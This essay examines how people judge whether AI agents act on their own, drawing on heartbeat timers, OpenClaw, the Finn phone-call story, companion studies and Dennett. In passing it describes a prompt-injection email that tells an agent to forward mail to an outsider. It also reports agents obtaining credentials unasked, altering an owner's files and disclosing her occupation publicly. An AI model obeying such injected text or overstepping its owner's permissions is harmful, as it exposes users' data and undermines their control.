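# How people judge whether an AI agent acted on its own

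## What it means for software to act on its own

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it use tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. Agents write code, answer customers and file expense claims, often while nobody is watching. Someone who finds the results may have to judge whether the software acted by itself or carried out what somebody had arranged, and whether it meant to do what it did. Such a judgment is an attribution. Over-attribution is crediting a system with more autonomy or intent than its behaviour and control structure support, and under-attribution is crediting it with less. The control structure is who or what starts a run, sets its goal, chooses the means and can stop it.

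There is no agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, acknowledges this and uses a loose definition that requires some degree of independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets a stricter standard. The model must direct its own process and tool use, whereas older software would follow a fixed script. Real products often fall between the two, since most business deployments, according to IMDA, mix fixed rules with some autonomy.

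### One run, from trigger to action

A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text. The rest of an agent is the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model: a loop that calls the model repeatedly, tools such as a mailbox or a database, saved notes that serve as memory, timers, and permissions.

Suppose a small shop has an agent that answers its email overnight. The owner is the operator, the person who configures and runs the agent, not the developer who built the model. She writes a page of instructions (be polite, resolve what you can, ask me before refunding more than £50), connects the mailbox and the order records, and sets a timer for 2 a.m. Engineers use the term "heartbeat" for a timer that starts an agent at set intervals without a message from its user.

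At two o'clock the timer fires. The scaffold combines the instructions, the notes from earlier nights and a list of unread messages into one long text and sends it to the model. The model returns a short text request to open the first message. Ordinary code opens it, adds the contents to the end of the long text and calls the model again. The message is from a customer whose parcel is a week late. The model's next output requests her order record, and the one after that proposes a £30 refund and a written apology. The scaffold checks each action against the permissions before carrying it out. In Anthropic's products, permissions have three settings: always allow, needs approval and block. The refund is under the limit, so the code pays it and sends the apology. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or an action needs the owner's approval and has to wait until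 morning.

The transcript is the record of the instructions, the agent's actions, the tool results and any reasoning the model wrote between steps, which engineers call its chain of thought.

The model does nothing between calls. It seems to watch the shop all night because a timer and a loop keep calling it. But the owner did not write the steps inside the loop, such as "refund £30 for a late parcel", and the plan can change as results come in. In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap. The agent doesn't have the cap, so it may stop and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again.

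### Four questions about control

The owner was asleep, which suggests that the shop's agent acted on its own, but she had also set the timer, written the goal and fixed the refund limit, which suggests that it didn't. The question is hard to settle because it combines four others, and a small change to the set-up can change the answer to one without changing the rest.

| Version of the overnight agent | Who started the run? | Who set the goal? | Who chose the means? | Who could have stopped it? |
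|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | The owner, through a timer | The owner | The model | The owner, if awake; the £50 limit, for large refunds |
| The owner wrote every reply in advance | The owner, through a timer | The owner | The owner; the model only matches replies to messages | The owner, if awake |
| A stranger's email contains planted instructions | The owner, through a timer | The stranger | The stranger and the model | The owner, if awake; a block on forwarding mail |
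| The owner sits at the screen and approves each step | The owner | The owner | The model proposes, the owner decides | The owner, at every step |

Saying that the model "chose" the means implies only that the step came from its output and that neither the instructions nor a fixed line of code dictated it. The developer still indirectly influences the choice, because training shapes which steps a model tends to produce.

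A customer with a late parcel could get the same apology whether the model composed it or the owner wrote it last week. An agent may also act on instructions that someone planted in the material it reads, a known attack called prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore its orders and forward the last ten messages to an outsider. Anyone who saw only the forwarded messages might conclude that the agent had gone rogue, when it was carrying out a stranger's goal.

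Researchers have drawn up scales of autonomy, and most of these scales cover one or two of the four questions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, grade an AI's agency by who sets the goal and who chooses the means. Agency is low if a person sets both, medium if a person sets the goal and the AI picks the means, and high if the AI determines both. They treat autonomy as continuous and many-sided, and say they vary only part of it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, offer a five-level scale with a column headed "Who's in Control?" At the first level, a program prints what the model returns. At the second, the model selects between two paths; at the third, it selects a tool and its settings; at the fourth, it determines whether the loop continues; and at the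 fifth, it writes and runs new code. The shop's agent belongs at the fourth level, where people determine which functions exist and the system determines which to run, when and how. Its level doesn't depend on who started it or whether anyone was awake.

IMDA's four degrees of human involvement, which cover the question of stopping, range from a person approving every action to a person at most auditing the record afterwards. Even the stricter arrangements can be weaker than they look, because users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, as Anthropic reports. Anthropic has added a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start and can still interrupt. An approval may be a considered decision or a reflex click, and the permission settings alone won't show which.

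### Capability, consciousness and intent

A system's capability, meaning what it can do, varies independently of how much it decides. IMDA calls the range of possible actions the action-space, which depends on the system's tools and permissions. If the shop's agent could refund any sum but had to follow a fixed procedure in every case, it could do a lot of damage while deciding almost nothing. An agent told to use its own judgment but able only to save drafts would decide nearly everything about the letters, but the owner would still have to send them.

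Whether the software was conscious has no bearing on who controlled the mailbox, because the timer would have fired at 2 a.m. either way. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review research on how people perceive minds, which sorts the capacities people ascribe into agency (planning, self-control, communication) and experience (pain, pleasure, feeling). People can credit a system with agency without crediting it with experience. In the surveys they cite, experts were sceptical that existing AI systems had experience. In 2020, about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the day were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. AI researchers later gave a median 1% chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and a 70% chance that they would by 2100.

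Intent is harder to separate from autonomy, but an employee who follows an order acts on purpose without acting on her own initiative. Carro and Lagnado distinguish the intention of the action, which means acting knowingly, purposefully and without outside constraint, from the intention of the outcome, which concerns whether the agent desired or predicted what followed. Both definitions are a little broad for judging a machine. The first includes freedom from constraint, which brings autonomy back in, and the second groups wanting a result with merely expecting it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) states more precisely that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect. Someone who goes to the fridge for a snack intends to eat, but doesn't thereby intend for the next person to find the snack gone.

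Evidence that an agent meant to do something does not by itself show that it wanted the result. Suppose the shop's agent clears the inbox by sending one reply to a mailing list of 400 people. The transcript may show that the model picked that command because it saved steps, which is some evidence that it meant to send the reply. But the model might not have considered that the reply would annoy 400 strangers, or it might have seen the annoyance as a drawback or as the aim.

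### The intentional stance

Attempts to justify saying that a program intended something usually start with the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) asks how an opponent might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. In what Dennett calls the physical stance, the opponent works from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature, which would succeed in principle but is hopeless in practice. In the design stance, the opponent works from the program and assumes that every part functions as designed. By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The practical option left was the intentional stance, in which the opponent asks what a rational player in that position would do to win.

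*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how to predict a thing's behaviour by taking the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs the thing ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. "Intentional" is a philosopher's term here that covers beliefs, hopes and fears as well as plans. Dennett capitalised the word in 1971 to distinguish it from the narrower idea of intending to do something.

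The intentional stance is easy to adopt, so it needs a test of whether attributing beliefs and desires improves our predictions. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. But everyone already knew it would, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power. For the overnight agent, the result depends on which behaviour we are predicting. Saying that the agent "wanted" to start at 2 a.m. predicts nothing that we couldn't learn from the timer, and we can predict the permission check equally well from the design stance. But a guess about the agent's goals and information is probably the best tool available for predicting what the letter to the annoyed customer will offer.

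Dennett's 1971 definition of an intentional system did not imply that such a system really has beliefs, and he was content to call whatever we ascribe to it "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". Ten years later, he claimed that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour. Freire and colleagues describe the stance as a practical strategy with no metaphysical implication, which fits the earlier paper better than the later one.

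One objection to the stronger claim is that it makes belief depend on the observer. A clever engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning its beliefs. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict human beings from physics alone, and so could treat us as the engineer treats the thermostat. Dennett replies that observers are free to choose a stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. The Martians might predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they would miss a real pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

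I find no such easy answer in the case of Ned Block's objection.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length. Each time a questioner types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belongs to the programmers. If Block is right, we can't tell whether a system is intelligent from its behaviour alone, because it also matters how the system produces that behaviour.

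Dennett's 1981 paper suggests a reply. A plain thermostat's mechanism could equally well regulate a water tank or a train. As the device gains a way to see shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it has fewer and fewer other possible uses, until its internal states can hardly be about anything except heating that room. Rich behaviour therefore severely constrains what is inside. The stored list would also have to be enormous. Block himself works through an estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations for an hour's talk, more than the number of particles in the universe, and answers that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. That seems a fair defence of a point about the concept of intelligence, but it gives no reason to suspect that any actual agent is a list.

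Another of Block's comparisons applies better to disputes about agents. A two-way radio also gives sensible replies, because there is a person at the other end. An agent account works the same way when its operator types the messages. An observer who applies the intentional stance to the account will predict its behavior well but credit the agent with what the operator wrote.

Dennett ends by separating two empirical claims. The first is that there is a real pattern in the behaviour, and the second is that a matching pattern inside the head produces it. He thought the first was beyond serious doubt for people and the second was likely but unproven. There is now some evidence on the first claim for language models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases, in three settings: kidney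 screening, a party game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments. They used some of the answers to infer a single number per case, which they treated as a degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the unseen answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, while weaker models did much worse. The study leaves open whether these are real beliefs, and it covers short decisions about a yes-or-no fact, not long tasks such as working in a mailbox overnight.

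The second claim is less certain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) allows that intentional language might describe an agent well even if researchers can find no matching, accessible representation inside it. It adds that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play.

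Philosophers disagree about what to conclude. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, that is good evidence that it really is an intentional agent. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers to speak of "quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". A passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) gives quasi-belief the same definition that interpretationists, who tie belief to successful interpretation of behaviour, give belief itself. The prefix means only that Chalmers is not claiming that this is what belief is. The weaker vocabulary is enough for deciding who ran the shop's mailbox.

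### What each observer can see

A journalist usually has the agent's outputs and the company's statements. The outputs may show what happened but not who started the run or wrote the goal, and the company has an interest in the answer. An investor sees demonstrations and filings. A demonstration can show a model choosing how to do a task on one occasion, but the presenter picked the task and the moment. A filing, like a statement, is the company's own description.

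An engineer with the code and the transcripts is much better placed to judge control, since the timer, the instructions and the permissions are there to read. The advantage is smaller for intent. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents trade honesty against confidentiality and finishing the task, follows Dennett in defending words like "deceive" because a goal inferred from the first half of a run helps to forecast the second half. It makes no claim about mental states. The study also uses the chain of thought where it is available, but reports that it fluctuates too much to establish, in many cases, whether an agent held a specific belief at a given moment or did something intentionally.

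## The features that make an agent look self-directed

Most people who encounter an AI agent see only surface features, such as a message they didn't ask for, a finished job or a name they remember from last week. They never see its timer, instructions or code. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists were studying how surface features lead people to attribute purposes to things, most famously in an experiment that used pieces of cardboard.

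### Cardboard, dots and infants

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They made the film by placing cut-out shapes on a glass plate and moving them slightly between exposures.

The first group of 34 viewers were asked only to write down what happened. All but one described the actions of living things, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining viewer described the film in geometric terms but called the large triangle "he" near the end. A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons, so their answers can't show that people do this spontaneously, but they show how closely viewers agreed. Thirty-five described the large triangle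 as aggressive or domineering, 33 thought the disc went into the house to escape the fight, and half told a story of two men fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards, and all but two still described human actions, though their stories varied far more.

Heider and Simmel traced viewers' interpretations of the film to particular movements. A sudden impact looks like a fight. The small triangle and the disc seem to be allies because they arrive, move and leave together. The experimenters said they were studying which patterns produce which interpretation, not whether the interpretations were correct. A person moved every piece by hand, so the shapes did not act on their own, and presumably no viewer believed that a cardboard triangle could get angry. People can write "the bully chased them" as a convenient description, and the experiment doesn't measure whether they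 would blame or fear the triangle.

Later researchers used much simpler displays. In *Perception of Animacy from the Motion of a Single Object* (2000), Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman showed viewers one small shape that crossed an empty field and changed speed and direction at the same moment. Viewers rated the shape as more alive when the speed change was larger and the turn was sharper. The ratings also depended on the object's shape and on whether it pointed along its path. Tremoulet and Feldman suggested that people see an object as alive when its path would otherwise be unlikely in that setting. Nothing visible had pushed the shape, so the change in motion seemed to come from the shape itself. Adding a second object can make the motion seem purposeful. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes two almost identical displays of circles, in one of which a red circle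 seems to "want" to catch a green one.

A goal is easiest to recognize when something changes its route but still heads for the same place. György Gergely and colleagues tested this with infants in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), whose title borrows Dennett's term. The infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The experimenters then removed the barrier. The infants now looked longer when the small circle made its familiar jump than when it took a new, straight path, and psychologists usually read longer looking as a sign of surprise. A comparison group had seen the same jump with the barrier standing out of the way, where jumping served no purpose, and showed no such difference. The first group seemed to expect the circle to take whatever route to its destination was sensible. Looking time is indirect evidence of what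 an infant expects, but adults can also infer a goal from what stays the same while the path changes.

Whether an agent looks self-directed also depends on the observer. *On Seeing Human* (2007), by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, proposes a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, the tendency to credit non-human things with human qualities. The theory draws on earlier research, and the paper reports no new experiment. The first factor is knowledge. People understand human minds better than any other kind, so they use that knowledge when a thing looks or moves like a person. The second is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, which should make people anthropomorphise more when a thing behaves erratically. The third is the wish for company.

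The same researchers and their colleagues later tested the two motives. In a 2010 series of studies led by Waytz, people whose computers gave them more trouble were more likely to say the machines behaved as if they had beliefs and desires. That is only a correlation, but in another of the studies the experimenters varied the descriptions of gadgets, and participants attributed more of a mind to the ones described as unpredictable. In a 2008 paper led by Epley, lonelier participants attributed more human-like mental traits to gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner. If the theory is right, two people can read the same record of an agent's run and disagree about how much of a mind it has, even if neither has missed a fact.

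### From cues to components

Each of these cues has a counterpart in ordinary parts of an agent's scaffold. OpenClaw is a convenient example because it is open source and its documentation is public. The agent runs on its owner's computer and exchanges messages with the owner through WhatsApp, Telegram and similar apps. According to UN University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026), the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, and it was briefly called Moltbot before it became OpenClaw.

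For an AI agent, the counterpart of self-started motion is any trigger other than a message from the user. *OpenClaw Architecture*, a technical walk-through, lists several: heartbeats, scheduled jobs, signals from other online services, and code that runs when some event occurs inside the program. Each starts the same kind of run as a typed message. The Hermes agent also has a heartbeat. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that the timer's prompt arrives as a normal user turn once the conversation is idle and the interval has passed. Like Tremoulet and Feldman's viewers, an owner who isn't watching the clock sees a change with no visible cause.

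The loop around the model makes it appear to pursue a goal. When a command fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the text and calls the model again, and the next output may be a different command. OpenClaw's model can use the computer's command line, which gives it many ways to attempt a task. *Four Things OpenClaw Got Right* relays reports from users whose agent lacked an API key, a credential that lets one program use another company's service. The agent opened a browser, went to Google's cloud console, configured the access and created the key. These reports are anecdotes, but they describe the same pattern as the infant experiment, in which the goal stays fixed and the way of reaching it changes.

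Some apparent persistence comes from a rule that a programmer wrote in advance. If OpenClaw can't deliver an alert because the messaging channel isn't ready, a fixed rule runs the whole heartbeat again a minute later. The model writes the message afresh but doesn't decide to try again, though the owner might think the agent was determined to get through.

The model retains nothing between calls, so an OpenClaw agent's continuing identity comes from a folder of plain-text files: SOUL.md for personality and values, USER.md for facts about the owner, MEMORY.md for long-term notes, and dated daily notes. The scaffold loads the core files at the start of each session. Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot* describes the daily notes as text that the tool can load into the model's context. *OpenClaw Architecture* stresses that this isn't learning in the usual sense, because the model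 doesn't change.

The character described in the files can also have several authors. Under the SOUL.md template, the agent may revise the file as it learns who it is, but should tell the user about any change. After a few months, a line about the agent's love of dry humour might have come from the template, the owner or the model, and a reader couldn't tell which from the text alone.

Agents can have a social life as soon as the output of one becomes the input of another. If every incoming message triggers a run, the exchange can continue without anyone typing. Heider and Simmel's viewers saw allies and enemies because the shapes moved in response to one another, and agents replying to one another have much the same effect. Some of the social structure may also exist before the first message. UN University describes Paperclip, a program in which the operator defines a company's mission and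 appoints an agent as chief executive, which then takes on other agents as specialists. A memo from the "chief executive" to its "staff" may contain sentences that nobody planned, but the job titles, budget and reporting lines come from Paperclip's design.

### One heartbeat, step by step

OpenClaw's heartbeat is a small mechanism, which its developers documented in detail on the *Heartbeat* page of May 2026.

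A program called the gateway runs continuously on the owner's machine and keeps the timer. By default the timer fires every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. Ordinary code then determines whether to call the model. It skips the run outside any active hours the owner has set, and postpones it while scheduled jobs are running. It also skips the run if the checklist, a file named HEARTBEAT.md, exists but contains only headings and blank lines.

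If the run goes ahead, the code sends the model a stored prompt in place of a user message, with instructions to read the checklist and follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. In the documentation's three-line sample checklist, the agent should scan the inboxes for anything urgent, check in briefly if it is daytime and nothing else is pending, and, if a task is blocked, write down what is missing and "ask Peter next time".

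The model can then use its tools over several steps, as in any other run. It finishes with either the acknowledgement or the text of an alert. If a reply starts or ends with the acknowledgement, the code removes it and discards the rest of the reply if that is 300 characters or fewer. An alert goes to the channel the owner has chosen. In May, the program sent nothing outside itself by default, so an owner who wanted messages had to turn them on.

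An empty checklist file stops the run. If the file is missing, the run continues and, according to the documentation, "the model decides what to do". An owner who never wrote a checklist therefore leaves more to the model than one who wrote a long one.

The chat history also hides the stored prompts and bare acknowledgements, although the underlying transcript can still contain them. At the default setting, the timer fires 48 times a day. If 47 of those runs end with nothing to report and one produces a message about a flight, the owner sees only that message. The agent seems to have suddenly thought of the flight because the owner sees neither the prompt that led to the message nor the other 47 runs.

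On Clawdbot's promotional page, one user calls it "a kinda awesome surprise" that the agent checks in during heartbeats. Whether the developers or the owner set that goal depends on the date, because the default prompt has changed. On 7 January, the default prompt in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) told the agent to consider outstanding tasks and "Checkup sometimes on your human" during the day. By 16 January, OpenClaw had replaced this with a stricter instruction to follow the checklist. By October, OpenClaw described the default as deliberately narrow, and an owner who wanted an occasional friendly check-in normally had to create a scheduled job for it.

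### The agent that telephoned its owner

The most widely told story about OpenClaw concerns Alex Finn, who runs an AI content company called Creator Buddy. According to NDTV's *Won't Stop Calling*, Finn posted that his agent, Henry, had got a phone number overnight from Twilio, a cloud telephone service, connected it to ChatGPT's voice interface, waited for him to wake up and then called him. "He now won't stop calling me," Finn wrote, and he asked whether this was artificial general intelligence. NDTV reported in its headline that the AI had gone rogue. *OpenClaw Architecture* tries to demystify a "3:00 AM phone call", which is probably a later version of the same story, although in Finn's own account the agent prepared overnight and called in the morning.

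A heartbeat can explain most of what happened. A timer fires during the night, the stored prompt goes to the model, and the agent uses the command line or a browser to set up the phone number. The agent doesn't have to wait continuously for Finn to wake, because the timer keeps firing and each run checks the time and the notes from earlier runs. The first run after a certain hour in the morning places the call. Repeated calls would follow if the notes recorded that the phone worked and no instruction told the agent to stop. This is an inference from how the software works. NDTV's report relies on Finn's post and a video of him talking to the agent by phone, and neither shows what triggered the overnight run. A scheduled job would explain the facts just as well as a heartbeat.

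More is known about the goal, because Finn explains how he sets Henry up in the Startup Ideas Podcast episode *Clawdbot Clearly Explained (and how to use it)* (2026), whose notes date from 27 January. He gives Henry a lot of personal and business context and makes it clear that he expects proactive behaviour. Henry does research while Finn sleeps and sends him a brief every morning. So Finn had already asked for overnight work followed by contact in the morning. Only the use of the telephone was new, and the model chose it if nobody had suggested it.

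NDTV quotes a commenter who replied that this was "automation + permissions + persistence" and that the agency was "still entirely human-defined". The first phrase describes the scaffold well. The second goes too far if Finn's account is accurate, because asking an agent to take initiative doesn't specify a phone call. *OpenClaw Architecture* breaks the event into a timer, a queue, a run and a tool, and says that no emergence is required. That is correct about what triggered the agent, but it doesn't explain the choice of a phone call either, since the timer and queue would have operated the same way if the run had ended in an email.

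Retelling a story can also leave out the person's part in it. UN University mentions an agent that filed a legal rebuttal to an insurance denial "without being asked". Clawdbot's promotional page quotes the user in what appears to be the same case. He says the agent "accidentally started a fight" with his insurer because it misinterpreted his response. By his account, then, the agent was acting on something he had written. Misreading an owner's message is a different problem from acting without one, even though the insurer would have received the same email in either case.

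### Twelve repositories and ten companions

Finn was astonished even though he had installed the agent himself. His post was also good publicity for his AI content business, so it is weak evidence of what he believed. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied people with less reason to exaggerate, users who had built or modified their own AI companions. A companion here is an agent with stored memories, a timer and tools, which someone keeps as a friend or partner. The researchers first read the source code of such companions, then interviewed ten people about living with one.

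The researchers found candidate projects through social media and eight searches of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They chose twelve of the 93 eligible projects. Four present the agent as a companion, four, including OpenClaw, as an assistant, and one, Letta Code, as both. The other three are components that plug into a larger system. The researchers examined each project's memory, persona, background activity, unprompted contact and actions in the outside world. They didn't run any of the software, so their findings describe what the code and prompts provide for, and a running system might behave differently.

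Companions and assistants share most of their machinery. In both, code creates an occasion for the model to act, and the model chooses what to do. They differ in what developers ask the model to produce. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an afternoon when the user never opens the application. In pulse, a companion, a heartbeat offers the model exploration, creation, contact with the user, or rest. Even if the model picks rest, the code saves a short note about the episode and feeds it into later heartbeats, so the companion may later mention what it "did" that afternoon. In Sentient, an assistant, the same gap allows a maintenance run that merges duplicate records, resolves contradictions and may update the system's picture of the user. Both systems run a model and save the result, but only pulse ends up with something like a private life.

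An agent's diary may have no effect on what the agent does later. The component dylan-heartbeat saves entries about the times when it sent no message, but the researchers found no code that gives those entries back to the model. A user who discovered the diary might still take it as evidence that the agent reflects between conversations.

The two groups of systems also differ in their reasons for contacting the user. Sentient uses a model to assess whether a suggestion is worth the user's attention at that moment. GAIA, another assistant, acts unprompted only on explicit reminders and tracked tasks. The companion Miru has a prompt that describes a long absence as possible coldness and silence as a reason for a light greeting. Someone who receives the greeting may feel missed, and cannot tell that a developer wrote this interpretation into the prompt.

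An agent may stay quiet because code holds its messages back or because the model follows an instruction. Sentient's code holds back notifications during quiet hours. GAIA's prompt includes an instruction to end a mistakenly triggered background run without notifying anyone, but no code enforces it. dylan-heartbeat pushes the model's output to the user's phone unless the output includes an explicit marker for no action. A message from this companion therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model decided to write, although people naturally assume it does.

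Agents also handle a user's refusal in different ways. If someone declines a mini-game in the companion N.E.K.O, the code waits longer before the next invitation. In the assistant Leon, a model judges whether the reply was a refusal, and if it was, code makes similar suggestions less frequent. GAIA only instructs the model not to repeat the offer. Miru adds the user's response to its record of the relationship. If an agent asks again next week, the user can't tell from the request whether the agent ignored an instruction or its code counted down a fixed delay.

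### "Waking him up was programmed"

The researchers interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37, whom they recruited on one social media platform because their public posts described agents they had customised. Nine regarded their agent as a romantic partner. The relationships had lasted between three months and two years. Six of the women had no programming experience beforehand, but all ten had set up at least part of their agent's system themselves. Five ran the same persona on more than one model or moved it between models, so they had seen in practice how much of the character was stored in their own files.

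One participant in the study, P10, had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school. Some time later, her agent woke on its schedule and searched the school's website. She hadn't asked it to, and she was moved. The interviewer asked whether knowing that a program had triggered the behaviour changed her feelings. She said it didn't. In her view "waking him up was programmed", but the agent had made its own choice about how to use the time once it was awake.

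P1 had built a monitoring mechanism that passed observations to her companion. She said the agent felt more like a being with a soul, although she knew that AI has no consciousness. Similarly, P2 valued an independent personality in a partner "even though that personality may be simulated".

These views affected what people built. P9 set up a file where her agent could record wishes it might never be able to fulfil. P10 went to great trouble to connect an email tool so that her agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters, but the agent used it only a few times. P3 deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, at what she called the agent's "strong suggestion". She had come to treat the agent as independent, so she left more for the model to decide.

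The women kept their authority in other respects, and overruled their agents even though they believed the agents made their own choices. P6 let her agent order takeaway food but had to confirm before it spent money. P1 cut her agent's file access to read-only after it altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. P9 demanded a deletion when her agent revealed her occupation in a forum post.

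P10's remark addresses two different questions about control, and she seems to have answered both sensibly. She had started the run through the schedule, and she knew that a timer triggered it. On her account, no instruction mentioned the school, so that step came from the model's output, and crediting the agent with it does not seem to be over-attribution. An engineer reading the code of pulse would divide the credit the same way, because the heartbeat leaves the model to pick among four kinds of activity. Feng and colleagues conclude that people locate autonomy at the point where the configuration leaves a decision to the model.

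Some details of her account could still be wrong, since the researchers didn't inspect the participants' set-ups. If P10's prompt told the agent to look into something she had mentioned, the model chose only which thing. The memory system had also narrowed the options, because a saved remark about a school is much more likely to lead to a search than an unsaved one. And models usually generate text with some randomness, so the agent might have looked up a recipe instead on a second run from the same notes. An outcome that the code leaves open isn't necessarily much of a decision, as when a music player shuffles songs.

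By Dennett's test, saying that the agent cares about P10's regrets is worthwhile if it predicts what the agent will do on other nights, after other remarks, better than saying that "it searches for something in its notes". One search can't show that. An open choice also doesn't support her comment that the school "mattered so much to him", which is a claim about feeling. Someone who correctly judges who picked the website can still be mistaken about why.

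The study gives better evidence that these beliefs can coexist than of how often they do. Its clearest statement of the distinction between waking and choosing comes from one participant, P10. The researchers looked for people who had built an agent and sustained a relationship with it, which excludes anyone who built one, saw only a timer and a text file, and lost interest. The three-factor theory predicts that people who want companionship from software will anthropomorphise it more than most, so the results may not apply to an engineer supervising a coding agent. They are still evidence against the assumption that people see autonomy in agents only because they don't know how agents work.

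### Which cues say anything about control

A cue helps observers judge who controls an account only if it is more common under one kind of control than another. Suppose 90 in 100 accounts run by software write in the first person, and so do 90 in 100 accounts where a human types the posts. An observer then can't use the word "I" to tell which kind of account they are reading, however strong an impression it makes.

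First-person language is weak evidence that an agent acted on its own. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) sorts human-like language in chatbot output into 17 types, using 2,000 real ChatGPT responses and the answers to 100 prompts designed to elicit such language. One of its five broader groups is the exercise of autonomy and agency, which includes phrases such as "I made several changes to". The responses came from older models, and the coders took a generous view of what counted as human-like. Even so, each of the 2,000 responses was a reply to a user's message, so the language of agency appeared without a timer or a long unsupervised run. *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that pronouns, hedges and emotional words can imply agency that the model may not have.

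Names and diaries are also weak evidence of self-direction. An agent's name comes from a persona file, which either an owner or a model may have written. A diary may exist because a prompt asked for one or because the model had room to produce one, but a person could also have written it. In dylan-heartbeat, the diary entries don't appear to influence anything afterwards. Accurate recall of an old remark is slightly more useful, because it suggests that something stored the remark and supplied it to the model again. This is evidence of memory, but it doesn't show who started the run.

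A system that seems less human than another can easily have more control over what it does. Xiao and colleagues class web-based chatbots and coding assistants as having weak behavioural cues because they have no body or gestures. But a coding assistant with a terminal may be choosing nearly every step of a long job, while an expressive avatar reads out a script.

Timing gives some evidence, but only about what triggered the agent. A message at 4 a.m. makes it less likely that the owner had just typed a request, but a scheduled job, a signal from another service or an owner who was awake could all produce it, so a single message at an odd hour proves little. Regular intervals over many days are better evidence of a timer, and researchers have used them that way on the agent forum Moltbook.

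The most informative cue is a change of approach after an unexpected obstacle. A fixed script can retry a failed step or switch to a backup that its programmer foresaw, but it is much less likely to discover that it lacks a credential, find the right page in an unfamiliar console and create one. An observer who sees an agent do this has good reason to think that nobody wrote out the steps in advance. A person could still have supplied the workaround at the time, so the cue is better evidence against a script than against a person directing the agent. The agent's written reasoning, if there is any, may help with the separate question of what it meant to do.

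These cues don't help much in judging who set the goal. In the October version of OpenClaw, the heartbeat's checklist is a private note attached to the timer. The owner can edit the note, and the model can replace all of it during a heartbeat, which changes the instructions for later runs. If a message arrives asking about an unpaid invoice, the line in the note that prompted it may have come from the owner or from an earlier run of the model, and the message could be the same either way.

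## How to establish who was in control

Someone can check an impression of who was in control if they have the agent's code, the product's design, records of its use, or permission to experiment on the agent. Each kind of access supports a different method, and the methods can give conflicting results for the same agent.

### Reading the code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent from its scaffold without running it. The paper rates applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. Two attributes cover impact: the actions the system can take and the environment it runs in. The other three cover oversight: whether a developer fixed the sequence of steps in advance, how often the system consults a person, and how much of its activity a person can see.

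Much of the scoring consists of looking for particular settings. One AutoGen setting determines when the software waits for human input. Its values are "always", which counts as lower autonomy, "terminate", and "never", which counts as higher. Another setting determines whether code written by the model runs directly on the machine or in a container isolated from the rest of the computer. A cap on the number of exchanges gives a middle score for orchestration, and no cap gives a higher one.

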